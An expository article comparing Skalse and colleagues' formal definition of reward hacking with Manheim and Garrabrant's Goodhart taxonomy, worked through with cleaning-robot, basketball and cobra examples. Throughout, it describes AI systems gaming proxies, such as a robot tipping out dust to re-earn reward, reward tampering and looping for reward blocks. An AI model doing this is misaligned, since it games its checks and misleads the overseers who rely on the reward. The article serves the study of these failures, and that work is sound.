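# Formal definitions of reward hacking compared with the four-way Goodhart taxonomy

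## Goals, proxies and what a definition of reward hacking must settle

Reward hacking occurs when a system does well on the quantity its designers told it to maximize but badly on the quantity they cared about. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The same problem occurs with exam grades, hospital targets and monetary policy, where it is usually called Goodhart's law. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to make the idea more precise. Some have sorted the failures by cause, and others have defined failure mathematically and proved when it can occur.

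*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean. Suppose the owner wants all three rooms clean, but the robot is rewarded only for the attic. The goal, G, also called the true reward, is the value to the owner of all the clean rooms. The proxy, M, is the value of the clean attic alone, which the robot is trained to increase instead. The discrepancy, ξ, is the proxy minus the goal, so M = G + ξ. In this example, ξ is the negative of the value to the owner of a clean bedroom and kitchen.

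A discrepancy between proxy and goal does no harm until something pushes the proxy up. This push is called optimization pressure, and writers model it differently. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a regulator who permits only states of the world in which the proxy M reaches some threshold c. A higher c means stronger pressure. Skalse and colleagues instead consider a search, such as gradient descent, that produces a sequence of candidate behaviors and tends to move toward higher proxy reward. The search need not find the best behavior, and they assume nothing about the path it takes because, they argue, nobody understands optimization in deep reinforcement learning well enough to describe it. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy keeps rising after the goal has stopped rising with it.

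### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

In 1971 the UK authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. The British economist Charles Goodhart called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), the reprint of a 1975 paper. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person post on a central-banking blog, evidently by Goodhart himself, gives more of the background. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each country chose the measure of money supply that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that governments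 had chosen as targets.

This led Goodhart to remark at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observations. Looking back, he saw two causes. People whose behavior a target is supposed to control have a reason to change that behavior to meet it. Authorities who have announced a target also want to show that they hit it, and may overlook manipulation that lets them claim success.

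The best-known wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had worded it in much the same way a year earlier. Her example was degree results. The more everyone expects a student to get an upper second, the less one can learn about the student from that result.

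Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences are about the measure and don't specify what happens to the thing measured. Inflation, for example, could end up lower than it would have been without a target, even though the money supply no longer predicts it. The sentences also don't specify how much loss would count as a failure, or why the relationship breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody had set out Goodhart's law or its relatives formally, and they concede that their own categories do not match what the original authors were discussing.

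### Policies, returns and visit counts

The mathematical framings that deal with reinforcement learning describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in one of a set of states, and the program takes one of a set of actions. The probabilities of the next state are fixed and depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead worth γ^t times an immediate one. The expected return, J(π), is the average total discounted reward from following the policy.

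This example uses one room of the robot's house, with γ = 0.9. The floor starts dirty. When the floor is dirty, the robot can vacuum, which leaves it clean at the next step, or wait. When the floor is clean, the robot can wait or tip out its dust bag, which makes the floor dirty again. The owner wants a clean floor, so the true reward is 1 for each step when the floor is clean. The designer has a sensor in the dust bag but none on the floor, so the proxy reward is 1 each time the robot vacuums a dirty floor.

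A visit count is the expected number of times a policy takes a given action in a given state, with later occasions discounted in the same way as rewards. The counts and returns for four policies are as follows.

| Policy | Vacuum dirty floor | Wait on dirty floor | Wait on clean floor | Tip out dust | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
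| Vacuum, then wait | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Vacuum with probability ½ at each step until clean, then wait | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 0 | 0.91 | 8.18 |
| Vacuum, tip out, repeat | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 |

The returns in the last two columns follow from the visit counts by multiplication and addition:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the visit count under π and the sum runs over every pair of state and action. To see why, think of the return as a long list of payments in order of date. The size of each payment, before discounting, depends only on which action the robot took in which state. One can therefore sort the list by state and action instead of by date and take the fixed price out of each group. What remains in the group is the expected, discounted number of occasions, which is the visit count. The whole thing works like a shop bill, with the reward function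 as the price list and the policy determining the quantities.

A policy's return is linear in its visit counts, and the true reward G and the proxy M each assign values to the same visits. Since M = G + ξ for every visit, the proxy return of any policy is its true return plus the return of the discrepancy ξ.

Return is not linear in the action probabilities, however. On the dirty floor, the third policy in the table has action probabilities halfway between those of waiting and vacuuming, but its true return is 8.18, far above the halfway figure of 4.5. A robot that tossed a single coin at the start, and then either vacuumed at once or waited forever, would average exactly 4.5, because tossing a coin between whole policies averages their visit counts. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hallway, where choosing left or right once and sticking to it is quite different from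 choosing afresh at every step. In the space of visit counts, policies of equal return lie on flat surfaces, and Skalse and colleagues treat that flatness as central to explaining why safe proxies are so rare.

### Selecting and intervening

"Optimizing a proxy" can mean selecting or intervening, and the two can go wrong for different reasons. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives an example of each. A coach who drafts basketball players by height is selecting, because the players' height and skill are already set and the coach only decides which players to take. Someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain is intervening. Umbrellas and rain are correlated, so selecting days when many people carried umbrellas would yield rainy days, but carrying an umbrella on a dry day doesn't affect the weather.

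In statistical notation, selection concerns E[G | M ≥ c], the average of the goal G among cases where the proxy M happens to be at least c. Intervention concerns E[G | do(M = m)], the average of the goal after someone sets the proxy to m. The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation. The two averages can differ by any amount. Manheim and Garrabrant assign two of their categories to selection alone. They argue that intervention allows a further kind of error, which depends on what causes what.

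Training a robot is harder to classify. The robot's actions change the house, so it intervenes in the ordinary sense. But a Markov decision process already includes the effects of every action in the probabilities that govern the next state. Each policy's visit counts are already worked out, so choosing among policies looks much like the coach's draft. The causal mistake, if there is one, was made earlier by the designer, who may have noticed that full dust bags and clean floors went together in houses where nobody tipped the bags out. The table shows that the two returns disagree about the tipping robot, but not why anybody expected them to agree.

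### Cause and outcome

Why a proxy fails and which results count as failure are separate questions. Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy addresses the first by sorting failures by cause: noise in the proxy (regressional), extreme conditions where old relationships no longer hold (extremal), the regulator's own interventions (causal) and other agents with their own goals (adversarial).

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" is less firm about outcomes. It first describes metrics used so hard that further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", then defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. These conditions differ, because the relationship can weaken without leaving anyone worse off. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a coach who picks players by height will find that height predicts skill less well among those players than it does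 in general. The team may still be a good deal better than one drawn at random.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original version of the taxonomy, objects that it leaves unclear what phenomenon "Goodhart" refers to, and that the regressional kind in particular does not feel like what the original law was about. Goodhart's recollections support the second point, since both of the mechanisms he described involve people reacting to a target rather than mere noise. The objection does not invalidate the list of causes, but it does mean that a reader who has identified the cause of a discrepancy still has to decide whether anything has gone wrong.

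In their formal definition, Skalse and colleagues ask whether there are two policies where one has the higher proxy return and the other has the higher true return. Other researchers ask whether a proxy that leaves something out must eventually harm the goal, or what happens to the goal's average value as selection on the proxy grows without limit. Each researcher has to choose what to compare the result with, and whether a possible loss is enough or the loss must actually occur.

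The vacuuming robot shows why these choices matter. Suppose training takes it from waiting, to vacuuming once, to tipping out the dust and starting again. Its proxy return rises from 0 to 1 to 5.26, while its true return rises from 0 to 9 and then falls to 4.74. Most people would call that reward hacking. Now suppose training jumps straight from waiting to tipping. The owner, who began with a dirty floor, now has a clean one about half the time and has never seen things get worse. The loss appears only in comparison with vacuuming once, which the robot never tried. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the two reward functions are hackable in both histories, because the definition depends on which policies exist, not on which ones training passes through. A definition that measured loss from the starting policy would count neither history as reward hacking, since 4.74 is still more than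 0. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and warn that a hackable pair of rewards is far from certain to be hacked.

The designer can see from the two columns of returns that the dust-bag sensor is a bad guide, but needs to know why to choose a remedy. Depending on the cause, the remedy could be a less noisy sensor, data from a wider range of houses or a bag that the robot cannot open.

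### Three tests of a framing

Any of these framings can give people a vocabulary. We can check whether a framing has produced more than that by looking for a theorem, prediction or experiment that came out of it. These tests are hard for a taxonomy to pass. Manheim and Garrabrant hoped theirs would help explain situations in policy and machine learning, but none of the tests measures whether people explain such situations better or choose better remedies.

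A theorem passes if one can check its conditions. The main impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly in any direction while the policy stays in the set. One can check whether a given class of policies meets this condition.

Goodhart's sentence, as it stands, makes no prediction that could turn out false. He wrote that a regularity will tend to collapse under pressure, but gave neither a date nor a strength of pressure, so a regularity that survives ten years of pressure is no evidence against his claim. Demski and Garrabrant come closer to a testable prediction when they suggest that the four kinds of failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial.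 Repeatedly finding adversarial failures under weak optimization, well before the others, would be evidence against that order, although the words "roughly speaking" allow some exceptions.

An experiment counts if the framing determined what its designer chose to vary or measure. A citation added afterwards is not enough. Plotting true reward and proxy reward during training and finding that the curves diverge confirms what everyone in this debate already accepts. But nobody would have had much reason to measure how often the proxy makes very large errors without a theorem whose result depends on that frequency.

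## The four-way taxonomy: sorting failures by cause

Scott Garrabrant posted the first version of the taxonomy online in December 2017. David Manheim then helped him expand it into the 2018 paper, which divides three of the four categories further. Garrabrant's post used V for the goal and U for the proxy, while the paper uses G and M.

The main reason to sort failures by cause is that the remedy depends on the cause, as it did with the dust-bag sensor. Suppose a company hires people by their scores on a test, and the top scorers turn out worse than it expected. If the scores are noisy, the company should keep hiring the top scorers but expect less of them. If very high scores come from an unusual kind of person who is bad at the job, it should hire people whose scores are good but not extreme. If the company coaches applicants for the test, it should stop coaching them. If applicants have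 got hold of the questions, it should write new ones.

Researchers still use the categories. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites them to distinguish harmless drift in a proxy from optimization that exploits the gap between proxy and goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses them to interpret measurements of how true reward departs from proxy reward.

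### Regressional: noise in the proxy

Anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy M as the goal G plus normally distributed random noise ξ, so M = G + ξ. A case with a very high M probably has both a high G and a high ξ. If G and ξ are independent and have zero mean and equal variance, the average goal value among cases with proxy value m is m/2. For example, job applicants who score 4 would have a true value of 2 on average, with luck accounting for the rest of their score.

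Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. He announced the paper in MIRI's *New paper* and illustrated every category with basketball. For example, height does help players, but the best player was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

The disappointment does not make the choice wrong. An applicant who scores 4 is still better on average than one who scores 3, so Garrabrant advises taking the option with the highest proxy value and finding a more tightly correlated proxy if possible. Someone who also wants to know how good the chosen option is can discount its score for noise or check it against a second measure with independent errors, as machine-learning researchers do when they set aside data for testing.

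Demski and Garrabrant recommend the discounted figure, called a Bayes estimate, but warn that it is often too hard to compute and is only as good as one's assumptions about the noise. They also give an example in which discounting changes the choice. The goal is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the noise is either +10 or −10 with equal odds. A reading of 9.5 then almost certainly means a goal value of −0.5, while a reading of −8.5 almost certainly means 1.5, so the option with the much lower reading is the better choice.

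Garrabrant's advice to take the highest proxy value therefore depends on how the noise is distributed. It is right for normal noise but can fail badly for other kinds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme discrepancies between the proxy and the goal are common enough, the highest proxy values go with lower values of the goal.

### Extremal: conditions the data did not cover

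A proxy can also fail because pushing it to an extreme leads to conditions unlike those in which people observed its relationship with the goal. For example, height correlates with basketball skill in the general population. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play. People of that height are too rare to affect the correlation, so it can't be used to predict this failure.

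Garrabrant's other example is sugar. Humans evolved to like it when it was scarce and correlated with nutrition, and they now eat enough of it to harm themselves. He counts a mismatch between old data and new conditions as Goodhart only if the conditions changed because somebody was optimizing the proxy.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide this category in two. In *model insufficiency*, the relationship between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but people have learned too simple a version of it. Suppose the benefit of a treatment at dose x is x − 0.01x², and doctors have data only for doses up to 5. The squared term never exceeds 0.25 in that range, so the doctors may reasonably use the dose as their proxy for benefit. But at a dose of 50 the benefit is only 25, and at 100 it is zero.

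In a *change in regime*, the relationship between the proxy and the goal differs from one region to another. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal as G = M + x while the proxy M is at or below some boundary a, and as G = M + y above it. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. If x and y are constants, the goal jumps only once, at the boundary. With a = 10, x = 0 and y = −8, the goal falls from 10 to about 2 as the proxy passes 10, and then starts to climb again, so the equation alone doesn't imply that further optimization will always be harmful.

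Garrabrant's post has an example in which harm does continue to grow. The goal G and the proxy M each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The average goal at proxy value m is then 0.8m, which rises without limit as m increases. But suppose only combinations within a fixed distance of the origin are possible. Garrabrant doesn't specify the distance, but if it is 5, M² + G² can be at most 25.

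| Proxy M | Highest possible G | Average G without the boundary | Average G with the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

At M = 3, the boundary excludes almost no points, and the average goal value is about 2.4. The average peaks at about 2.7 when M is near 3.7. Beyond that, the boundary matters more than the correlation, and the possible point with the highest proxy value is M = 5, G = 0. The boundary removes only about one point in 5,000, so the correlation measured over all possible points is still 0.80.

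Optimization pressure here is the number of points someone samples before keeping the one with the highest proxy value. The best of a thousand points typically has M near 3.2 and G near 2.5, while the best of a million has M near 4.2 and G near 2.4. Sampling a thousand times as many points therefore slightly lowers the goal value. The fall is slow at first, and it would take trillions of samples to come close to M = 5 by chance. A search that could move directly toward high proxy values would get there much sooner.

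The remedy is to choose options with high proxy values, but not so high that the options are unfamiliar. Demski and Garrabrant describe one way to do this, called quantilization, which starts with a trusted set of options, keeps the top-scoring fraction f and picks from those at random. If the proxy's average error over the trusted set is at most c, then its average error among the options kept is at most c/f, because at worst all of the error is in the top fraction. With c = 0.1 and f = 1%, the bound is 10. Demski and Garrabrant do not know where the trusted set would come from or how anyone would estimate c.

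Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, is fairly optimistic about regressional and extremal failures. He thinks limits on optimization and outside checks, especially before a system moves beyond its data, could deal with them. He is much more worried about causal failures.

### Causal: interventions that break the relationship

Height is correlated with basketball skill, but someone who takes up basketball to get taller will be disappointed, because practice doesn't affect height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions that can break a correlation, according to where they act.

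In a *shared-cause intervention*, the regulator changes something that affects both the goal and the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Suppose each of two test scores is the sum of this skill and unrelated factors, and the variance of the skill is three times that of the unrelated factors. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.75. If the teacher brings every student up to the same high level of skill, both scores rise and the correlation between them disappears. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a Goodhart effect, though they accept that the students may be better off. They worry that a teacher who still relies on the first score to improve the second may then waste effort or do harm.

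In an *intermediary intervention*, the regulator changes something between the goal and the proxy. The vacuuming robot's sensor responds to dust in the bag, which normally comes from the floor. Pouring dust into the bag from a bucket raises the reading without cleaning the floor. In *metric manipulation*, the regulator sets the proxy directly. For example, a teacher could change grades, or a robot's owner could hold down the sensor.

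Manheim and Garrabrant have been inconsistent about whether causal failures require a mistake. In one of their examples, a regulator uses a model of wind speed to place windmills, which then slow the wind. They write that this kind of failure needs no uncertainty or incorrect understanding, but later blame mistaken or missing understanding or a lack of foresight. In his follow-up, Manheim calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding". The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding, since the regulator may have understood the wind as it was but not what the windmills would do to it.

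A causal mistake does not always lead to a causal failure. A regulator may believe that the proxy depends directly on the goal when both depend on a third factor. If the regulator only selects among existing cases, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the resulting error as regressional or extremal.

Garrabrant proposes two remedies. One is to choose among existing options instead of intervening, as a researcher does when picking the algorithm that performs best on some test inputs, since picking an algorithm doesn't change how well it works. The other is to use statistics to work out what causes what, and to intervene only if the proxy causes the goal.

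Manheim doubts that statistics can identify causes well enough. He argues that even randomized trials do not reveal the full causal structure unless they test every combination of factors. His example is people who kill birds to protect crops, forgetting that the birds also eat pests. He also argues that telling an AI system to keep its impact small would not help, because the system would estimate its impact with the same faulty causal model. He expects causal mistakes to appear when systems are fully deployed rather than in earlier tests, since testers usually work in simple settings where they already know what causes what.

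### Adversarial: other agents respond

In the first three categories, only the regulator optimizes. The last category adds other agents with their own goals. Aspiring professional basketball players, for instance, might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by whether the regulator has given the agents an incentive.

Even without an incentive, an agent can exploit a selection that it knows the regulator will make. The taxonomy links this to Campbell's law, Donald Campbell's claim that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it. In the taxonomy's model, the regulator's proxy is the regulator's goal plus another quantity, X. The agent selects states of the world by its own proxy, which is the agent's goal multiplied by X.

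A small example shows why an agent would choose such an odd proxy. Suppose that X and the agent's goal can each be +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the regulator's goal has the same value in all of them. The agent keeps the states where the product of X and its goal is +1, meaning that both are +1 or both are −1. Its goal still averages zero. The regulator then selects for a high proxy value, which discards the states where X is −1 and leaves only the state where both are +1. The agent's goal is now +1, while the regulator's goal is unchanged. If the agent had done nothing, the regulator's selection would have left the agent's goal at an average of zero.

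This model assumes that the agent changes which states are available, but not how the regulator measures them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) instead uses Campbell's name for an agent that makes its output harder to evaluate, and offers only conjectures about that case.

Cases with an incentive are called *cobra effects*. The regulator adds its own proxy to the agent's goal, and the agent raises the proxy in a way the regulator overlooked. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect when the agent changes what causes what, as the breeders did. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, like a hunter who breeds no snakes but brings in the ones that are easiest to catch, far from any village.

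Garrabrant offers little in the way of remedies. Employers can keep their measures secret from employees, but he doubts that secrecy would work against an AI system much more intelligent than people. His other idea is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that nobody has room to add anything else. For example, a plan chosen only for reaching Mars as fast as possible might leave no room for a hidden scheme to build a dangerous machine on the way. But it might also subject the crew to fatal acceleration, which would be an extremal failure, and Garrabrant says it is not a good plan.

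### Telling the categories apart

The taxonomy includes claims about when a failure should disappear. If normally distributed noise is the only problem, options with higher proxy values should remain better on average at every level of the proxy. Extremal failures should vanish when the goal and the proxy jointly follow a normal distribution with no boundary, while regressional failures remain. Causal failures should vanish when people choose among cases that arose without their interference.

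One can use these claims to diagnose a failure. Suppose a school notices that pupils with large vocabularies write good essays, makes everyone memorize word lists and sees no improvement. The school could then look at the essays of pupils who had equally large vocabularies before the lists. If those pupils write well, the problem is probably causal. If they write badly too, it is probably extremal, and a less intensive version of the program might have worked.

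But only some of these claims are predictions. The claim about the normal distribution is mathematical, so no observation could refute it. The one about causal failures is close to a definition, because Garrabrant would have put a failure that persisted under pure selection into another category. The claim that the highest proxy value remains the best choice has more content, but the example with noise of ±10 shows that it holds only for some kinds of noise. Demski and Garrabrant's order of appearance and Manheim's expectation about deployment could both turn out to be false, but neither came with a measure of optimization strength that would let an experimenter determine whether it was.

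### Objections and Manheim's reply

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* uses the basketball example to criticize the regressional category. If seven-footers are better on average than men of 6'3", height is still a good measure at the upper end. It is an imperfect measure, but no more so after selection than before.

The critic concedes that the correlation usually falls among selected cases, as it did for the coach's players. If the goal and the noise are normal with equal variance, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 over all cases but 0.32 among cases where the proxy is more than two standard deviations above its mean. In both groups, an extra point of proxy goes with an average of half a point more of the goal. This is a collapse in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense if one looks at the correlation, but not if one looks at the half point. The half point matters more to someone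 deciding whether to optimize further, so the critic's argument is stronger. He would either drop the category or count only failures that go beyond the unavoidable loss from using an imperfect measure.

He also finds the "adversarial" category too broad. It covers both executives who inflate earnings to get bonuses and machines that tamper with their own reward signal, and he isn't sure these belong together. He would separate incentives whose best outcome is the wrong one from incentives that point the wrong way only in places, such as a tax rule that discourages people just below a threshold from earning more.

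His third complaint is that the other categories are statistical, while "adversarial" is about agents. This difference makes it hard to compare the categories and show that they don't overlap or that they cover everything. He had largely given up this objection by the time he wrote, because he doubted that any single formalism could capture Goodhart's law.

Manheim replied in a comment that the 2018 paper had addressed some of these points by clarifying the subtypes and the link between regressional failure and the way correlated quantities separate at their extremes. He agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. In a later paper on multi-agent systems, he had concluded that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

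If Manheim's reply is right, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure but not how the failure works, so an adversarial failure also needs a label from one of the other categories. The 2018 paper already suggests this. It uses a teacher who changes grades as an example of causal failure when the teacher is the regulator, and of adversarial failure when the teacher is someone the regulator is trying to control.

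*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a later proposal by Mateusz, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, tries to describe every Goodhart failure in one vocabulary, as a mistake about a causal diagram. People can be wrong about which things affect which (causal failures), about the form of the effect (extremal failures), or about the random influences on it. Adversarial failures occur when the world has changed between learning the diagram and using it.

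Regressional failures fit less well. Mateusz says they occur when an action affects the measure directly as well as through the goal. But the noise in Manheim and Garrabrant's equation is there whether or not anyone acts, and an action that raises the measure without going through the goal sounds more like what they call metric manipulation. Using a single vocabulary has therefore shifted a boundary between the categories.

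### Sorting specification problems

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), Krakovna and Kumar tried to match the taxonomy with another classification of AI safety problems. That classification distinguished the ideal specification (a perfect description of what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer states), and the revealed specification (what an observer would infer from the system's behavior). Krakovna and Kumar added the model specification (the best reward function available in the chosen formalism) and the implementation specification (the code that runs). They then assigned a type of failure to each gap between specifications.

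| Gap | Problem | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot fully express the goal | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer chose a poor reward function | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The system tampers with its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The system behaves unreliably, for example by exploring unsafely | None |

Krakovna and Kumar put two familiar problems in the extremal row. In a boat-racing game, a program went in circles hitting the same reward blocks instead of following the course, which they call a change in regime. They call it model insufficiency when a robot breaks a vase because its reward function gives the vase no value. Their example of tampering is a simple game in which the program should deliver diamonds but can alter its reward function so that rocks count too.

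The mapping helps someone who wants to know which part of the design to fix, but it stretches the categories. The difference between the goal and the best available reward function is a systematic error, not random noise. The robot may break the vase on its first trip across an ordinary room, without any extreme conditions. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure whether the model specification separates regressional from extremal failures. They couldn't assign adversarial failures to a single place in the mapping, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the goal and the proxy. One of them later wrote that the post had received less discussion than hoped, and took this as a sign that connecting such classifications is less valuable than it had seemed.

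The robot that tips out its dust and vacuums it up again is just as hard to classify. Krakovna and Kumar would probably treat it like the boat and call it extremal. Like the cobra breeders, though, it produces more of what it is rewarded for removing, which would make it adversarial. If we regard the robot as the owner's tool and not as a separate agent, the owner has intervened through it and the failure is causal. The extremal label suggests training the robot less hard, which would make tipping less likely but still possible. The other two suggest sealing the dust bag, which would make tipping impossible.

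## Hackability: when two rewards rank policies differently

People can agree about the tipping robot's returns but disagree about whether its failure is extremal, causal or adversarial. Skalse and colleagues base their definition only on returns. A true reward and a proxy form a *hackable pair* if switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

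If no such switch is available, the pair is *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may still give equal returns to two policies that the owner values differently, or different returns to two policies that the owner values equally.

Unhackable pairs are of little interest when the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or when one is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist. If so, a designer might be able to write a proxy that is simpler than the goal but still safe to optimize.

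### Why the best policy is not enough

The dust-bag sensor rewards the robot for vacuuming, and nothing discourages it from tipping the dust out again. Suppose the designer adds a penalty for tipping. Vacuuming a dirty floor is worth 9 to the owner if the floor then stays clean, because 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and tipping out the dust takes the same 9 away. The designer gives the robot a reward of 9 for each vacuuming but has to guess the right penalty.

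| Policy | True return | Proxy return, charge 9 | Proxy return, charge 8.5 | Proxy return, charge 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vacuum with probability 0.15 at each step until clean, then wait | 5.74 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 5.74 |
| Vacuum, then wait | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Vacuum, tip out, repeat | 4.74 | 4.74 | 7.11 | 9.47 |

A penalty of 9 makes the two returns equal for every policy, so the rewards are equivalent, even though the true reward is for clean floors and the proxy is for vacuuming and not tipping. Skalse and colleagues use this kind of rewriting, called potential shaping, in one of their proofs.

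With a charge of 8, the best policy under the proxy is to tip endlessly. Raising the charge to 8.5 makes the proxy favor the right policy, which is to vacuum once and then wait. But the pair of rewards is still hackable, because a robot that vacuums hesitantly could switch to endless tipping, which would raise its proxy return from 5.74 to 7.11 and lower its true return from 5.74 to 4.74.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, consider only the policy with the highest proxy return. They call the proxy misspecified if that policy's true return is below the highest possible true return. By this definition, a proxy with a charge of 8.5 is not misspecified.

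Skalse and colleagues require more because training often stops at a policy that isn't the best one. The robot might settle on endless tipping and never discover that waiting earns a higher reward. The policy can also change suddenly during training. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true and proxy rewards rose together until the true reward collapsed. They also cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. An unhackable proxy would be safe no matter which policies training produced along the way.

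### Simpler proxies for the cleaning robot

The household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen shows how a simpler proxy can be safe or unsafe. Suppose at first that the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, which gives it eight policies. A reward is a list of three values, one for each room in that order, and the return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

Let the true reward be (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0), so the designer has left out the kitchen. Any switch that raises the proxy return raises it by at least 1. The robot may also stop cleaning the kitchen, but that subtracts only 1 from the true return, so the true return can't fall and the pair is unhackable. If the designer also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy is (1, 0, 0). A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic then raises its proxy return from 0 to 1 and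 lowers its true return from 2 to 1.

A designer could also include every room but ignore differences in their value. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is safe if the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2), because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, which total 2.5. The proxy still gives more reward for cleaning those two rooms than for cleaning only the kitchen, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

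Skalse and colleagues' intuition that a proxy can leave things out if all of them together matter less than any one thing that remains isn't a reliable rule. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.8 for the kitchen, and the designer leaves out the kitchen. Switching from the attic and kitchen to the bedroom alone raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the true return from 1.8 to 1.5. The kitchen's value has to be compared with the smallest gap between two proxy returns, which is 0.5 here. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for the general case and concluded that every pair of sets of rooms has to be compared.

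They also define a stricter relation, *simplification*. A proxy is a simplification of the goal if it turns at least one of the goal's strict preferences between policies into a tie and never reverses a preference or breaks a tie. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is a simplification of (1, 1.5, 2), since it merges eight different true returns into four proxy returns. But (1, 1, 0) isn't a simplification of (1, 1, 1), even though the pair is unhackable, because it breaks a tie. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen are equally good for the owner, but their proxy returns are 1 and 0.

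Two people with conflicting goals can share a simplification. If one owner values three rooms at (1, 1.5, 2) and another at (2, 1.5, 1), they disagree about whether a robot with time for one room should clean the kitchen or the attic, but the proxy (1, 1, 1) is safe for both.

Because returns are sums, a tie between two policies tends to force other ties. Suppose an owner doesn't care whether the attic is cleaned when the other rooms are clean. Cleaning the attic must then be worth zero, so the owner can't care about it when the other rooms are dirty either. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, which this tie flattens into a square.

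### Why chance makes safe proxies rare

The robot may instead clean each room with some probability. If it changes its probabilities from (0.5, 0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0.6, 0), it cleans the bedroom slightly more often and stops cleaning the kitchen. Its return under the proxy (1, 1, 0) rises from 1 to 1.1, but its true return under (1, 1, 1) falls from 2 to 1.1. The earlier argument for safety no longer holds, because it relied on every increase in proxy return being at least 1.

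In a later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse points out that functions in general can have safe simplifications. His example uses two functions common in neural networks: ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and tanh(x), which rises steadily from −1 to 1. No change in x raises one and lowers the other, although ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value and tanh does not.

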